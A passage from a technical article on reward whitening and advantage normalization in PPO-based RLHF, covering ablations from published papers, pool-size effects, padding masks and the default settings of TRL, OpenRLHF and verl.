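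Hugging Face's earlier trainer does something in between. It excludes padding when it computes m and s, but it whitens every position and doesn't reset the filler before running GAE. Suppose a response ends 20 tokens before the end of its row, with filler after it. GAE carries the filler's negative rewards back to the end token, shrinking them by a factor of 0.95 at each step. They add up to the penalty for about 12 tokens, so stopping 20 tokens early avoids much less penalty than the formula suggests. With λ = 1, the filler would add exactly the same penalty as real tokens, and the incentive to stop early would disappear.

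OpenAI's code reshuffles the batch before each pass and whitens each minibatch separately, so a response's rewards, advantages and critic targets can change from pass to pass, depending on which responses share its minibatch. Huang and colleagues note that this doesn't happen with one minibatch per batch, in which case whitening once is enough.

### The ablation on Reddit summaries

Huang and colleagues ran PPO with and without reward whitening on Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They whitened the advantages in both cases, so the test measures what reward whitening adds to advantage whitening. They didn't split the batch into minibatches, so all its summaries shared the same mean m and standard deviation s. Each run made about 8.6 passes through the Reddit posts, with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and a sampling temperature of 0.7.

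The researchers used GPT-3.5 to compare each model's summaries with the human ones on the validation posts. They asked it which summary better covered the important points without irrelevant details, and they randomized the order of each pair. They trained the main PPO models with four seeds per size but don't state how many seeds they used with whitening.

Whitening lowered the win rate and made the summaries shorter. The paper plots both results but gives no numbers for the models trained with whitening. For reference, the best 6.9-billion-parameter model won nearly 80% of its comparisons.

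The evidence is weakest for the smallest models. Two of their PPO runs over-optimized the reward model, which makes any average over a few seeds unstable. GPT-3.5's preferences also matched those of the 1-billion-parameter reward models on only about 40% of comparisons, against 73% for the 2.8-billion and 77% for the 6.9-billion models. With so little agreement, a lower win rate as judged by GPT-3.5 doesn't show that PPO was worse at optimizing the reward model's score.

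Huang and colleagues then compared summaries of similar length. They divided the length of each summary by the length of the human summary of the same post and plotted the win rate against the logarithm of that ratio. In the plot for the 6.9-billion-parameter models, which shows one seed, the models trained with and without whitening had similar win rates across lengths.

### What the comparison at equal length shows

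The win rate rose with length in these experiments, so a model that writes shorter summaries can have a lower overall win rate without being worse at any particular length. As an invented example, suppose both models win 50% of the time with short summaries and 80% of the time with long ones. A model that writes 80% long summaries then wins 74% overall, while one that writes 30% long summaries wins 59%. Huang and colleagues report the same pattern.

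Whitening may still be harmful, because it seems to have shortened the summaries, and comparing summaries of equal length leaves out that part of its effect. Whether this matters depends on why GPT-3.5 prefers longer summaries. Huang and colleagues suggest that it may simply favor length, or that longer summaries may really be better. If GPT-3.5 is biased, whitening did little damage, but if longer summaries cover more of the post, the lower win rate reflects a real loss of quality.

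Matching on length can also hide differences in skill, because the models may write short summaries for different posts. If one model writes short summaries of simple posts and the other of complicated ones, equal win rates among those summaries don't imply equal skill. A cleaner test would give both models the same posts and the same length target.

Length alone can account for much of PPO's apparent gain. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) grouped responses by length in 20-token ranges and compared reward model scores before and after PPO within each group. In the standard setting on WebGPT, a question-answering dataset, the gain within groups was only 2% of the total gain. In a similar check, however, Huang and colleagues' PPO models beat the fine-tuned models at every length. Their length comparison was therefore sensitive enough to detect a difference as large as the one between fine-tuning and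 PPO.

That result is also modest evidence, since the plot shows only one seed, that whitening did not shorten summaries simply by slowing training. Whitening could have slowed training by giving the critic targets on a shifting scale. PPO made summaries longer than those of the fine-tuned models, so slower training would have left them shorter and lowered the win rate. But a model that had merely learned less should also have done worse at equal length, somewhere between the fine-tuned model and the full PPO model. At equal length, the whitened model did about as well as the full PPO model.

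The per-token penalty fits the pattern better because it discourages length directly and leaves the ranking of equally long responses unchanged. It should also be the main effect of reward whitening once the critic has adapted, since advantage whitening already removes the overall factor of 1/s from the policy loss. At the 0.033 points per token estimated above, ten extra tokens would have to raise the score by a third of a point to offset the penalty. This is still a candidate explanation, because Huang and colleagues neither derived the penalty nor tested for it. Its size in their runs depends on the average reward and on how their code treated padding.

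Two changes to the experiment would test whether the per-token cost shortens the summaries. The first is to divide the rewards by s without subtracting the mean, which keeps the change of scale but removes the cost. If the cost was responsible, the summaries should return to their usual length. The second is to subtract enough from every score to keep the mean token-level reward negative throughout training, and to shift the critic to match. If the cost was responsible, whitening should then lengthen the summaries. If the cause is instead the scale of the critic's targets, neither change should affect length in this way.

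### Evidence from related methods

Other direct tests of reward whitening in PPO are hard to find. The closest is in *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024), a paper on training a chat model. Its PPO subtracts the reward of a baseline response from each score, and an ablation compares runs with and without this subtraction under the same settings. The reward rose in much the same way in both, but with the subtraction it started near zero, and the paper reports steadier training. The ablation measures reward, KL divergence and training loss, but not whether people prefer either model's answers. The subtraction also shifts the scores without rescaling them, so it could not create a per-token penalty.

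*HAPO* (2025) gives a clearer sign, from reasoning models, that normalization can interfere with length. It trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using a reward for correct answers plus w times a reward for brevity. Across three mathematics benchmarks, answers averaged 3,937 tokens at w = 1 and 3,934 at w = 0.1, although lowering w should have made them longer. Only removing the brevity reward entirely made a clear difference, raising the average to 5,674 tokens. Accuracy was lower at the intermediate weights, at about 59% for w = 0.1, compared with 62% for w = 1 and 66% for w = 0.

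*HAPO* suggests that GRPO's normalization partly cancels changes to w, but leaves the question to future work. The arithmetic supports this. When all answers in a group are correct, their rewards differ only by the brevity term, and dividing by the group's standard deviation brings that term to the same size whether w is 1 or 0.1. Here normalization enlarged an existing brevity reward, whereas reward whitening in PPO can create a length penalty that nobody specified.

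Developers who want shorter responses can instead subtract a fixed amount per token, so the penalty stays the same when the zero point moves or the scores rise. Those who don't want a length incentive can leave the rewards unwhitened. The GAE function in verl, an open-source framework for reinforcement learning with language models, does this and whitens only the advantages.

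## Normalizing advantages over a minibatch, a batch or all devices

Many PPO implementations standardize the advantages just before the policy update, whatever they have already done to the scores. Once GAE has produced an advantage for every token, the code computes

$$\tilde A_t = \frac{A_t - \mu_A}{\sigma_A},$$

where μ_A and σ_A are the mean and standard deviation of the advantages in some pool of tokens.

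The four-token response from the first section has advantages of 1.789, 1.683, 1.345 and 0.595. Suppose the advantages in its batch have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1.2. Whitening then gives 1.16, 1.07, 0.79 and 0.16. PPO still makes every token more likely, but the end token now has about a seventh of the first token's weight instead of a third.

The critic has to learn from the raw advantages. The GAE function in verl computes the critic's targets first and whitens the advantages on the next line. If it whitened the advantages first, the four targets would be 4.16, 4.27, 4.39 and 4.56 instead of 4.79, 4.88, 4.95 and 5.00, and they would change whenever the rest of the batch changed.

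### A common factor cancels

Multiply every score, every critic prediction and β by the same positive number c. The token-level rewards, the surprises δ and the advantages then all grow by a factor of c, which whitening removes:

$$\frac{cA_t - c\mu_A}{c\sigma_A} = \frac{A_t - \mu_A}{\sigma_A}.$$

With c = 10, the example response scores 50, β is 0.5, the critic's first prediction is 30 and the first advantage is 17.89. The batch's advantages have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 12, so the whitened advantage is still (17.89 − 4) / 12 ≈ 1.16 and the policy gradient is unchanged.

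For the policy, the scale of the scores therefore matters only relative to β. Whitening leaves the critic's targets in reward units, so a poorly chosen scale can still slow the critic's learning and introduce its errors into the advantages. A fixed score of −1 for unfinished responses also breaks the cancellation, unless developers multiply it by c too.

Adam already cancels most of the effect of a constant factor in the gradient, as an earlier section explained. For this reason, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compare gradients only by direction. In their experiments on simulated control tasks, every policy update has the same length regardless of the gradient's size, so dividing a batch's advantages by their standard deviation changes nothing, and only subtracting the mean can change the update.

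Dividing advantages by their standard deviation still matters with Adam because it gives successive batches equal weight. If one batch's advantages have a standard deviation of 1.6 and the next batch's have 0.4, the first raw gradient is about four times as large as the second. By default, Adam averages squared gradients over roughly the last thousand steps, so it leaves that ratio nearly intact. Whitening the advantages makes the two gradients about equally large.

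### Small advantages become large ones

Giving every batch equal weight is a drawback when one batch contains less useful information than another. Advantages of −2, −1, 1 and 2 have a standard deviation of 1.58 and become −1.26, −0.63, 0.63 and 1.26. Advantages of −0.02, −0.01, 0.01 and 0.02 become the same four numbers, although they differ by a hundredth as much. The whitening function that Huang and colleagues reprint adds 10⁻⁸ to the variance, but this has a noticeable effect only when the standard deviation is down to about 0.0001.

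Small advantages are also more likely to consist of noise. Suppose the critic's errors add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every advantage. Early in training, real differences between tokens have a standard deviation of 1.5, so the total standard deviation is 1.58 and whitening reduces the noise to 0.32. Later, the real differences shrink to 0.05, so the total is 0.502 and the noise after whitening is almost 1. The noise in the policy's update has tripled even though the critic's errors have not grown.

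Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, call whitening "fundamentally problematic" because dividing by σ_A keeps updates large as a policy approaches the optimum, when they argue that advantages should shrink toward zero and updates should fade. Adam would undo part of that fading even without whitening, because it divides each update by a running average of gradient size, which also falls when gradients shrink slowly.

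Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, the policy succeeds on every prompt with the same probability, and the critic predicts that probability correctly.

| Success rate | Raw advantage of a failed response | After whitening |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| 90% | −0.9 | −3.0 |
| 99% | −0.99 | −9.95 |
| 99.9% | −0.999 | −31.6 |

As the policy improves, PPO penalizes each remaining failure more strongly, even if the response was marked wrong only because the reference answer was faulty. Clipping the probability ratio doesn't shrink these gradients until a token's ratio reaches the limit.

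Qi and colleagues also object to subtracting the mean, because it makes any positive advantage below the mean negative. Whether this does harm depends on the critic. If the critic is accurate, advantages average about zero, so subtracting the mean changes little. If its predictions are 0.5 too low everywhere, an advantage of 0.3 should be −0.2, and subtracting the mean of 0.5 corrects it. But if the critic is right on half the prompts and 1 point too low on the rest, the mean is also 0.5, and subtracting it changes a good token's advantage on a well-predicted prompt from 0.3 to −0.2.

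### Minibatch, batch and devices

The result of whitening depends on which advantages share a mean and a standard deviation. OpenAI's 2019 code whitened each minibatch separately. This can change an advantage's sign. If a batch of advantages −2, −1, 1 and 2 is split into minibatches (−2, −1) and (1, 2), whitening each minibatch makes the −1 positive and the 1 negative, while whitening the whole batch keeps both signs.

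| Pool | −2 becomes | −1 becomes | 1 becomes | 2 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole batch | −1.26 | −0.63 | 0.63 | 1.26 |
| Minibatches (−2, 2) and (−1, 1) | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Minibatches (−2, −1) and (1, 2) | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The second row loses the difference between large and small advantages. In the third row, two signs are wrong, so PPO would discourage a response that did better than expected and encourage one that did worse.

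Pools can be smaller than developers intend. Large models train on many devices at once, each of which holds part of the data. If every device whitens only its own part, a minibatch of 64 responses on eight devices becomes eight pools of 8. Code that splits a minibatch further to save memory can shrink the pools again if it whitens each piece separately. To use one pool across all devices, each device only has to share the count, sum and sum of squares of its advantages. Every device can then compute the same μ_A and σ_A.

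The table gives the typical sampling error for several pool sizes, assuming each response is one independent draw from a normal distribution. A pool contains many more tokens than responses, but advantages within a response tend to be correlated, so treating each token as an independent draw would understate the error.

| Responses in the pool | Typical error of the mean, in standard deviations | Typical error of the standard deviation |
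|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.35 | 25% |
| 64 | 0.13 | 9% |
| 512 | 0.04 | 3% |
| 1,024 | 0.03 | 2% |

When advantages are normalized over a pool of 8 responses, the update for one response can easily be a quarter larger or smaller depending on the other seven. With a pool of 512, the effect is negligible. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style introduction, gives the noisy statistics of small pools as one reason why PPO often trains more stably with large batches.

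A larger pool isn't better if it includes responses that the update leaves out. *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (2025) describes a method that generates many responses and trains only on a subset with widely varying rewards. In an experiment that used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, computing the mean and standard deviation from the selected subset worked better than using all the responses. The paper attributes this to the advantages in each update then adding up to zero.

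Long responses also count for more when the mean and standard deviation are computed over tokens. Suppose a 100-token response has an advantage of 1 at every token, and a 300-token response has an advantage of −1 at every token. Averaged over responses, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so whitening changes nothing. Averaged over tokens, the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so whitening changes the advantage at each token to 1.73 in the short response and −0.58 in the long one. verl's GAE function averages over tokens.

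### Padding and tool output

Padding distorts the mean and standard deviation if the code includes it in the calculation. For example, the advantages −1, 0, 2 and 3 have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.58. Adding four padding positions set to zero lowers the mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.22.

| Advantage | Whitened without the padding | Whitened with the padding |
|---|---|---|
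| −1 | −1.26 | −1.22 |
| 0 | −0.63 | −0.41 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 1.26 | 2.04 |

The positive advantages are now much too large because the code subtracted only half of the true mean. Even when the true mean is zero, padding that fills half the table inflates every whitened advantage by a factor of 1.41. The size of the update then depends on how much response lengths vary in the pool, and one very long response adds padding to all the other rows.

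A mask solves this by marking which positions to include. verl passes the mask to its whitening function and applies it again when summing the loss, so padding has no effect even if whitening gives it a nonzero value. For models that use tools, the mask also excludes tool output, since the policy didn't generate those tokens.

### A separate pool for every prompt

GRPO normalizes advantages over the smallest pool, the responses to a single prompt. With rewards of 0 or 1, dividing by their standard deviation gives more weight to very easy and very hard prompts. If one response in eight is right, the division raises its advantage from 0.875 to 2.65, a factor of 3, whereas if four are right, it raises their advantages from 0.5 to 1, a factor of 2.

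Graded rewards make the distortion larger. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to one with 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation turns both into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The paper's method subtracts the mean and multiplies by 6, which gives −3, 0 and 3 for the first group and −0.3, 0 and 0.3 for the second. With all other settings fixed, this led to faster improvement and higher peak rewards than dividing by the standard deviation. Reward model scores are graded too, so per-prompt scaling would give a trivial difference in score the same weight as a large one.

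Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, add a statistical objection to small groups. They assume N rewards for a prompt, each equal to a true baseline plus independent normal noise ε with variance σ². The group's variance D² includes the response's own reward, so its expected value depends on that reward:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D^2 \mid \varepsilon_i\big] = \frac{(N-1)^2}{N^2}\,\sigma^2 + \frac{N-1}{N^2}\,\varepsilon_i^2.$$

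In a group of 4, the expected variance is 0.56σ² if the response is exactly average and 2.25σ² if it is three standard deviations better. The divisor is therefore about twice as large for the outstanding response, which makes its advantage too small. In a pool of 1,024, the same response raises the expected variance by less than 1%.

The proof shows that the divisor isn't constant, but its standard for bias is odd. Under that standard, the estimate is biased unless its average equals ε itself, and even division by the exact σ would fail. A standardized value in a group of N responses can't exceed √(N−1), or 2.65 for eight responses, so advantages can't grow without limit when a group's rewards are nearly equal, although Hu and colleagues warn that they "explode". Nearly equal rewards cause the same problem as small advantages in PPO, because normalization gives meaningless differences as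 much weight as real ones.

### Comparisons between pools

*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* ran the largest early test, training over 250,000 agents on five simulated robot tasks. It sampled design choices at random and trained each configuration with three seeds. In the group of choices that covered normalization, whitening the advantages in each minibatch seemed to make little difference. The study judged each option by its 95th-percentile score and sampled the learning rate along with the other choices, so it would have missed any benefit that a better learning rate could also provide.

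Hu and colleagues cite that study as the source for whitening over the whole batch, although it tested minibatches. Their basic method, REINFORCE++, has no critic. Each token's advantage is the score minus the KL penalties from that token onward, standardized over a batch that typically contains 1,024 or more responses. A second version, for tasks with several responses per prompt, first subtracts the mean score of the responses to the same prompt. They compared both versions with GRPO on several tasks, and the last row of the table uses the second version.

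| Test | GRPO | REINFORCE++ |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-Arena-Hard, general instructions | 46.8 | 46.7 |
| 30 competition problems from 2024, used for training | 95.0 | 71.0 |
| The 2025 competition after that training, one attempt | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| The same, 16 attempts | 0.4 | 40.0 |
| Logic puzzles, average | 55.7 | 62.1 |
| MATH-500, after training on similar problems | 73.0 | 72.0 |
| AIME 2024, eight attempts, after the same training | 19.0 | 21.0 |
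| Mathematics with Python tools, average of five tests | 22.6 | 24.1 |

The first row is closest to ordinary RLHF. Hu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 20,000 prompts, using a reward model trained on about 700,000 comparisons. GRPO and REINFORCE++ tied, although GRPO drew four responses per prompt and REINFORCE++ only one. GRPO's KL divergence rose faster, which Hu and colleagues interpreted as a sign of reward hacking. But REINFORCE++ puts the KL penalty into the reward, while GRPO uses a separate loss with a different formula, so the difference may not be due to whitening at all.

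The seemingly dramatic result after training on 30 problems needs to be interpreted cautiously. The score of 40.0 with 16 attempts is exactly 16 times the single-attempt score of 2.5. If both figures come from the same samples, 40.0 is the highest value possible, and the model never solved the same problem twice in its 16 attempts. The single-attempt scores also differ by less than one problem in a 30-problem competition.

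In the tests with Python tools, most of the improvement over GRPO came from one benchmark, AIME 2025, where the 7-billion-parameter model trained with the second version scored 27.2 against GRPO's 21.9. The average difference on the other four benchmarks was only 0.6 points. PPO averaged 21.9 across all five, but it also differs in the critic and the KL term, so this result doesn't show how PPO would do with a different pool.

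*Part I*, subtitled *Tricks or Traps?*, better isolates the effect of the standard deviation. It used Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained on sets of 5,000 easy or hard mathematics problems, with 128 prompts per batch and eight responses per prompt. Dividing by the batch-wide standard deviation instead of the prompt's own made training more robust, which the paper shows in accuracy curves for six benchmarks, without a single summary number. This isn't fully independent support for REINFORCE++, since Jian Hu co-wrote both papers.

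Another experiment in *Part I* subtracted the batch mean without dividing by the standard deviation. On easy problems, the models soon got nearly everything right, so the rewards' standard deviation fell quickly. Dividing by it then amplified small differences, as in the earlier example, and made training unstable. Without the division, training was more stable and accuracy was higher. On hard problems, the rewards stayed varied and the two versions performed about equally well. Computing the standard deviation over the whole batch therefore doesn't prevent the amplification when rewards become alike throughout the batch.

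Normalization made less difference in larger experiments. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, with 48 prompts per batch and 16 responses per prompt. All their variants subtracted the prompt's mean, then divided by the prompt's standard deviation, divided by the batch's, or did not divide. The three performed similarly, and they chose the batch version because it was marginally better. Across their experiments, normalization mainly affected how efficiently a run used its computing time and had little effect on its eventual performance. Hu and colleagues cite this work as confirmation of their method, but they state the result more strongly than its main text does.

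*Magistral* (2025), on Mistral's reasoning model, likewise reports no significant difference in accuracy or in the growth of response length between normalizing over a minibatch, over a prompt's responses or not at all. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), results for a 1-billion-parameter model differed about as much between normalization variants as between two random seeds, after only 80 training steps. For models that use software tools, *SeeUPO* (2026) reports an average success rate of 60.8% with batch statistics and 60.3% with group statistics. The gap was wider when one success in four attempts was enough, at 72.9% against 70.1%.

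### Tests with a critic

These comparisons provide little evidence about the choice between a minibatch and a full batch in PPO. PPO usually draws one response per prompt, so it has no group from which to compute a standard deviation, and its critic already supplies a separate baseline for each prompt. The combination that *Part I* favors, a per-prompt mean with a batch-wide standard deviation, is therefore close to what PPO does when it whitens over the whole batch. The main argument for a large pool in PPO is that estimates from more samples have less sampling error. The harm from dividing by a very small standard deviation should apply more directly to PPO, because it doesn't depend on where the baseline comes from.

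Qi and colleagues tested this with a critic. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 1,500 iterations, each using 1,024 responses in four minibatches. The model could already sometimes solve the 1,460 mathematics problems it trained on, so a sound method should reach nearly full reward. Their policy loss, DPPO, limits the absolute change in a token's probability, whereas PPO's limits the ratio of the new probability to the old. By the time they tested whitening, they were also restricting the critic's predictions to the range of possible rewards and training the critic directly on the final outcomes.

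Removing whitening left the training reward about the same but improved accuracy on AIME 2025, a competition the model had not trained on. The range of the advantages grew during training with whitening, as expected from the table of success rates, but stayed small without it. By the time the range had grown, the model had nearly fitted its training problems, so large updates could do little to improve it on those problems and could still harm its performance on others.

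On a set of 40,300 problems, Qi and colleagues started from a recipe that worked well without whitening and added whitening back. The range of the advantages grew again, but less, and leaving whitening out brought only modest gains. They suggest that training had not yet converged. They still recommend raw advantages as the default, which goes somewhat beyond this evidence. Their experiments with 30-billion-parameter models and with rewards from grading rubrics compare recipes that differ in both whitening and the limits on the critic's predictions, so these experiments can't separate their effects. In an earlier step, plain PPO's reward collapsed while DPPO stayed stable with whitening still in place, so whitening alone doesn't explain the collapse.

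Wei and colleagues used whitening in all their PPO runs and varied the batch size. In one set of experiments, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,000 mathematics problems, with batches of between 4 and 4,096 responses. PPO generally did better than GRPO with small batches, and GRPO caught up at 256 or 1,024 responses, depending on how heavily PPO relied on its critic. PPO therefore kept its lead despite the noisy statistics from small batches. But GRPO's statistics came from even smaller pools of at most 16 responses, and PPO's critic was given access to the reference answers. The experiments don't show whether PPO would have done better without whitening.

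All of these critic-based tests used mathematics problems or rubrics, without a reward model trained on human comparisons. Scores from such a reward model usually keep varying even when the policy is good, so their standard deviation is less likely to approach zero than that of rewards of 0 or 1. It can still fall as the policy's responses become more alike. Little evidence is available from PPO with learned reward models. Kutalev and Markoff preferred whitened advantages to scores normalized with moving statistics, but they didn't report a run without either.

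Developers can keep the main benefit of whitening by measuring σ_A over the first few batches, once the critic has adapted, and dividing the advantages by that constant for the rest of the run. Multiplying the scores, the critic's predictions and β by a common factor multiplies the constant too, so the factor still cancels. Because the constant is fixed, advantages that shrink later in training stay small instead of being scaled back up.

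## Order of operations and default settings in TRL, OpenRLHF and verl

Most developers apply these operations by turning on options in a framework, and the effect of an option depends on the steps before and after it. The table compares two versions of TRL with OpenRLHF and with verl's core algorithm file. Its rows follow the order of the code in TRL's earlier trainer.

| Step | TRL 0.11.4 | TRL 1.9.0 (July 2026) | OpenRLHF 0.10.2 | verl 0.5 |
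|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalize scores | Off by default; running statistics | No option | Off by default; probably constants stored with the reward model | No such step |
| Clip scores | Off by default | No option | −10 to 10 | No such step |
| Penalize unfinished responses | No option | Off by default; subtracts a fixed amount | Optional; multiplies or replaces the score | No such step |
| Apply the KL penalty | β starts at 0.2 and adapts | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 | User sets β |
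| Whiten token-level rewards | Off by default | Off by default | No option | No such step |
| Run GAE | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 | User sets λ |
| Whiten advantages | Always, over the batch on each device | No setting; the reproduction it follows whitens them | On by default, over all devices | Always, over the batch passed to the function |

Frameworks that adjust the scores do so before applying the KL penalty. The same β can therefore have very different effects in two frameworks, or in one framework with an option on or off.

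### TRL's earlier trainer

With the earlier trainer, developers write their own loop that generates responses and scores them. They then pass the scores to a function called `step`. In Hugging Face's code, `step` does the following:

1. If `use_score_scaling` is on, it adds the batch to the running statistics and divides the scores by the running standard deviation. If `use_score_norm` is on too, it subtracts the running mean first.
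2. If `score_clip` has a value, it caps the scores at plus and minus that value.
3. It computes the token probabilities under the policy and the reference model, along with the critic's predictions.
4. It charges the KL penalty at every token and adds the score at the last one.
5. If `whiten_rewards` is on, it whitens the token-level rewards.
6. It runs GAE, computes the critic's targets and then whitens the advantages.
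7. It splits the batch into minibatches and updates the model, making four passes by default.

Both kinds of whitening happen once, before the split, and not in every minibatch as in OpenAI's 2019 code.

According to Hugging Face's documentation for version 0.11.4, the four options in this list are all off by default. `use_score_norm` does nothing unless `use_score_scaling` is also on, while `score_clip` works alone. A developer who wants standardized scores clipped at 0.3 might set `use_score_norm` and `score_clip` but forget `use_score_scaling`. The code would then clip the raw scores, turning the example batch of 1, 2, 4 and 5 into four scores of 0.3.

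The trainer also appears to compute score and advantage statistics over different sets of responses. The object that keeps the running score statistics receives a handle for communicating with other devices, but the whitening function receives only the local advantages and their mask. The batch size setting applies to each device. A run with 16 responses on each of eight devices would therefore whiten advantages separately within each device's 16 responses, even if its score statistics covered all 128.

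The starting β of 0.2 matters for longer than the word "adaptive" suggests. The controller aims for a KL divergence of 6 nats, with a setting called the horizon at 10,000. verl's file contains a controller with the same settings, which updates β by the rule

$$\beta' = \beta\left(1 + \mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}} - 1,\,-0.2,\,0.2\Big)\cdot\frac{n}{\text{horizon}}\right),$$

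where n is the number of responses in the batch. With TRL's default batch of 128, this changes β by at most 0.26%, compared with 2% in the runs of Ziegler and colleagues. Halving β takes at least 270 batches, or about 35,000 responses. A short run may therefore end before the controller has corrected a β that doesn't suit the reward model.

### What TRL 1.9.0 kept

TRL 1.9.0 keeps only `whiten_rewards`, which is still off by default. The score options probably disappeared when Hugging Face replaced the trainer. Hugging Face's guide for 1.9.0 describes an implementation based on the reproduction by Huang and colleagues, which had reward whitening but no running score statistics. The guide still labels its benchmark "PPO v2", the name of the separate trainer that Hugging Face documented in June 2024. If the options were removed with the old trainer, their absence isn't evidence that Hugging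 Face tested them and found them harmful.

The newer defaults closely match the reproduction, including the four passes over an undivided batch and the limit of 53 tokens. The penalty for a missing end token is off by default, but both of the guide's example commands set it to 1, so a developer who relies on the defaults doesn't reproduce the guide's benchmark. PPO is also now in the `trl.experimental` module, so its settings may change more readily than those in the main library.

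### OpenRLHF's stored mean and standard deviation

The *OpenRLHF* paper lists reward normalization and advantage normalization "with global statistics" among its measures for stable training. Its launch script turned on reward normalization with `--normalize_reward`. In a test on 160 prompts, GPT-4 preferred the PPO model to the fine-tuned model 63.5% of the time, with a standard error of 3.8 points, but the paper reports no run without normalization for comparison.

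The flag is now called `--reward.normalize_enable`, following the convention in OpenRLHF's *Common CLI Options* of adding "enable" to an on/off setting when its name doesn't already show that it is one. Version 0.10.2 no longer accepts the old ungrouped flags, so an old script should fail at launch instead of training on raw scores without warning.

Evidence conflicts about which mean and standard deviation the flag uses. OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide* describes "online running mean/std normalization of raw rewards", which would work like the option in TRL's earlier trainer. But the configuration file of OpenRLHF's Llama 3 reward model on Hugging Face contains a mean of −0.751, a standard deviation of 3.513 and a `normalize_reward` switch set to false. Normalization with running statistics would not need a mean and standard deviation saved with the reward model.

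The guide also shows the flag in the command that starts a separate reward server. That server only scores responses, so it is a natural place to apply constants stored with the model, and the flag more likely uses those than running statistics. Developers can check their own version by scoring the same response at the start and end of a run with the flag on. The two scores will match if the flag uses stored constants and will almost certainly differ if it uses running statistics.

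If the constants are fixed, OpenRLHF's method resembles the one Ziegler and colleagues used. However, the constants may come from the reward model's comparison data instead of the starting model's responses, and the configuration files don't show which source is used.

A second Llama 3 reward model on Hugging Face, a small Pythia model and a Gemma 2 model have the same fields. The last column shows how many raw scores would fall outside OpenRLHF's default clipping range of −10 to 10 if they were normally distributed with the stored mean and standard deviation.

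| Reward model | Stored mean | Stored standard deviation | Raw scores outside the clipping range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF's Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | −0.75 | 3.51 | 0.5% |
| Second Llama 3, 8 billion | −0.97 | 3.51 | 0.6% |
| Pythia, 160 million | 0.32 | 10.32 | 33% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.04 | 1.97 | less than one in a million |

With normalization off, the default range would clip a third of the scores from the Pythia model, whose Hugging Face file lists by far the largest spread, and almost none from the Gemma 2 model on Hugging Face. If the reward model normalizes its output before the clip, the range extends ten standard deviations on either side of the mean and clips almost no scores from any of the models.

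A critic copied from the reward model needs the same normalization constants. If it lacks them, `--critic.freezing_steps` can hold the policy fixed for the first updates while the critic adjusts.

### Custom reward functions in OpenRLHF

Developers can replace the reward model with a Python function. Such a function has no configuration file, so if the normalization flag relies on constants stored there, the developer has to normalize the rewards inside the function. The default clip is a separate setting and may still apply, in which case scores of 40 and 90 on a 0-to-100 scale would both be clipped to 10.

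The function returns `rewards`, which OpenRLHF uses to compute advantages, and `scores`, which it uses to filter responses when dynamic filtering is on. The example in the version 0.11.2 documentation returns the same values for both. This works for rewards of 0 and 1, but normalized values should go only in `rewards`. A typical filter keeps scores from 0 to 1, so if `scores` held standardized values, it would discard below-average responses and some of the best ones.

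### Unfinished responses on a normalized scale

TRL 1.9.0 subtracts a fixed amount from the score of a response without an end token. OpenRLHF instead applies `--reward.stop_properly_penalty_coef` to the reward of a response that hit the length limit. A coefficient between 0 and 1 multiplies the reward, and a negative coefficient replaces it.

Multiplying by a factor between 0 and 1 works for rewards of 0 and 1 because it never raises them. But if rewards are centered at zero, it raises every negative one.

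| Score of the finished response | Subtract 0.5 | Multiply by 0.5 | Replace with −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| −0.5 | −1 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| −2 | −2.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

If a prompt usually leads to a score of −2, multiplying the score of a response that hits the length limit raises it to −1. PPO would then reinforce the failure to stop, as it can when a fixed score replaces a low one. A recipe for checkable answers can therefore fail when developers reuse its coefficient with a normalized reward model, even with unchanged code.

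### Where verl whitens advantages

In verl's core algorithm file, the function `compute_gae_advantage_return` whitens the advantages near its end, just after computing the critic's targets. Its arguments are the token-level rewards, the critic's predictions, the response mask, γ and λ, and none of them turns whitening off. The file explicitly allows developers to register their own estimator under a new name, so they can follow Qi and colleagues in using raw advantages.

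Choosing another built-in estimator also changes the normalization:

| Estimator | Subtracts | Divides by |
|---|---|---|
| GAE (PPO) | Critic's predictions, then the batch mean | Batch standard deviation |
| REINFORCE++ | Batch mean | Batch standard deviation |
| REINFORCE++ with baseline | Prompt mean, then the batch mean | Batch standard deviation |
| GRPO | Prompt mean | Prompt standard deviation, unless switched off |
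| RLOO | Mean of the prompt's other responses | Nothing |

PPO usually draws one response per prompt, and changing the estimator to GRPO without raising that number leaves the scores unnormalized. For a group of one, verl sets the mean to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, so the raw score becomes the advantage. With the example scores of 1, 2, 4 and 5, training would make all four responses more likely. RLOO also falls back to the raw score. REINFORCE++ with baseline has no prompt mean to subtract either, but its batch whitening still centers the scores. OpenRLHF's guide requires more than one response per prompt for all three methods.

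verl's GAE function also treats padding differently from TRL's earlier trainer. Its loop skips every position that the mask excludes, so whitened padding could not offset part of what a response saves by stopping early, as it does in TRL. If a developer added reward whitening to verl, the same function could therefore shorten responses more than it did in TRL.

### Moving β between frameworks

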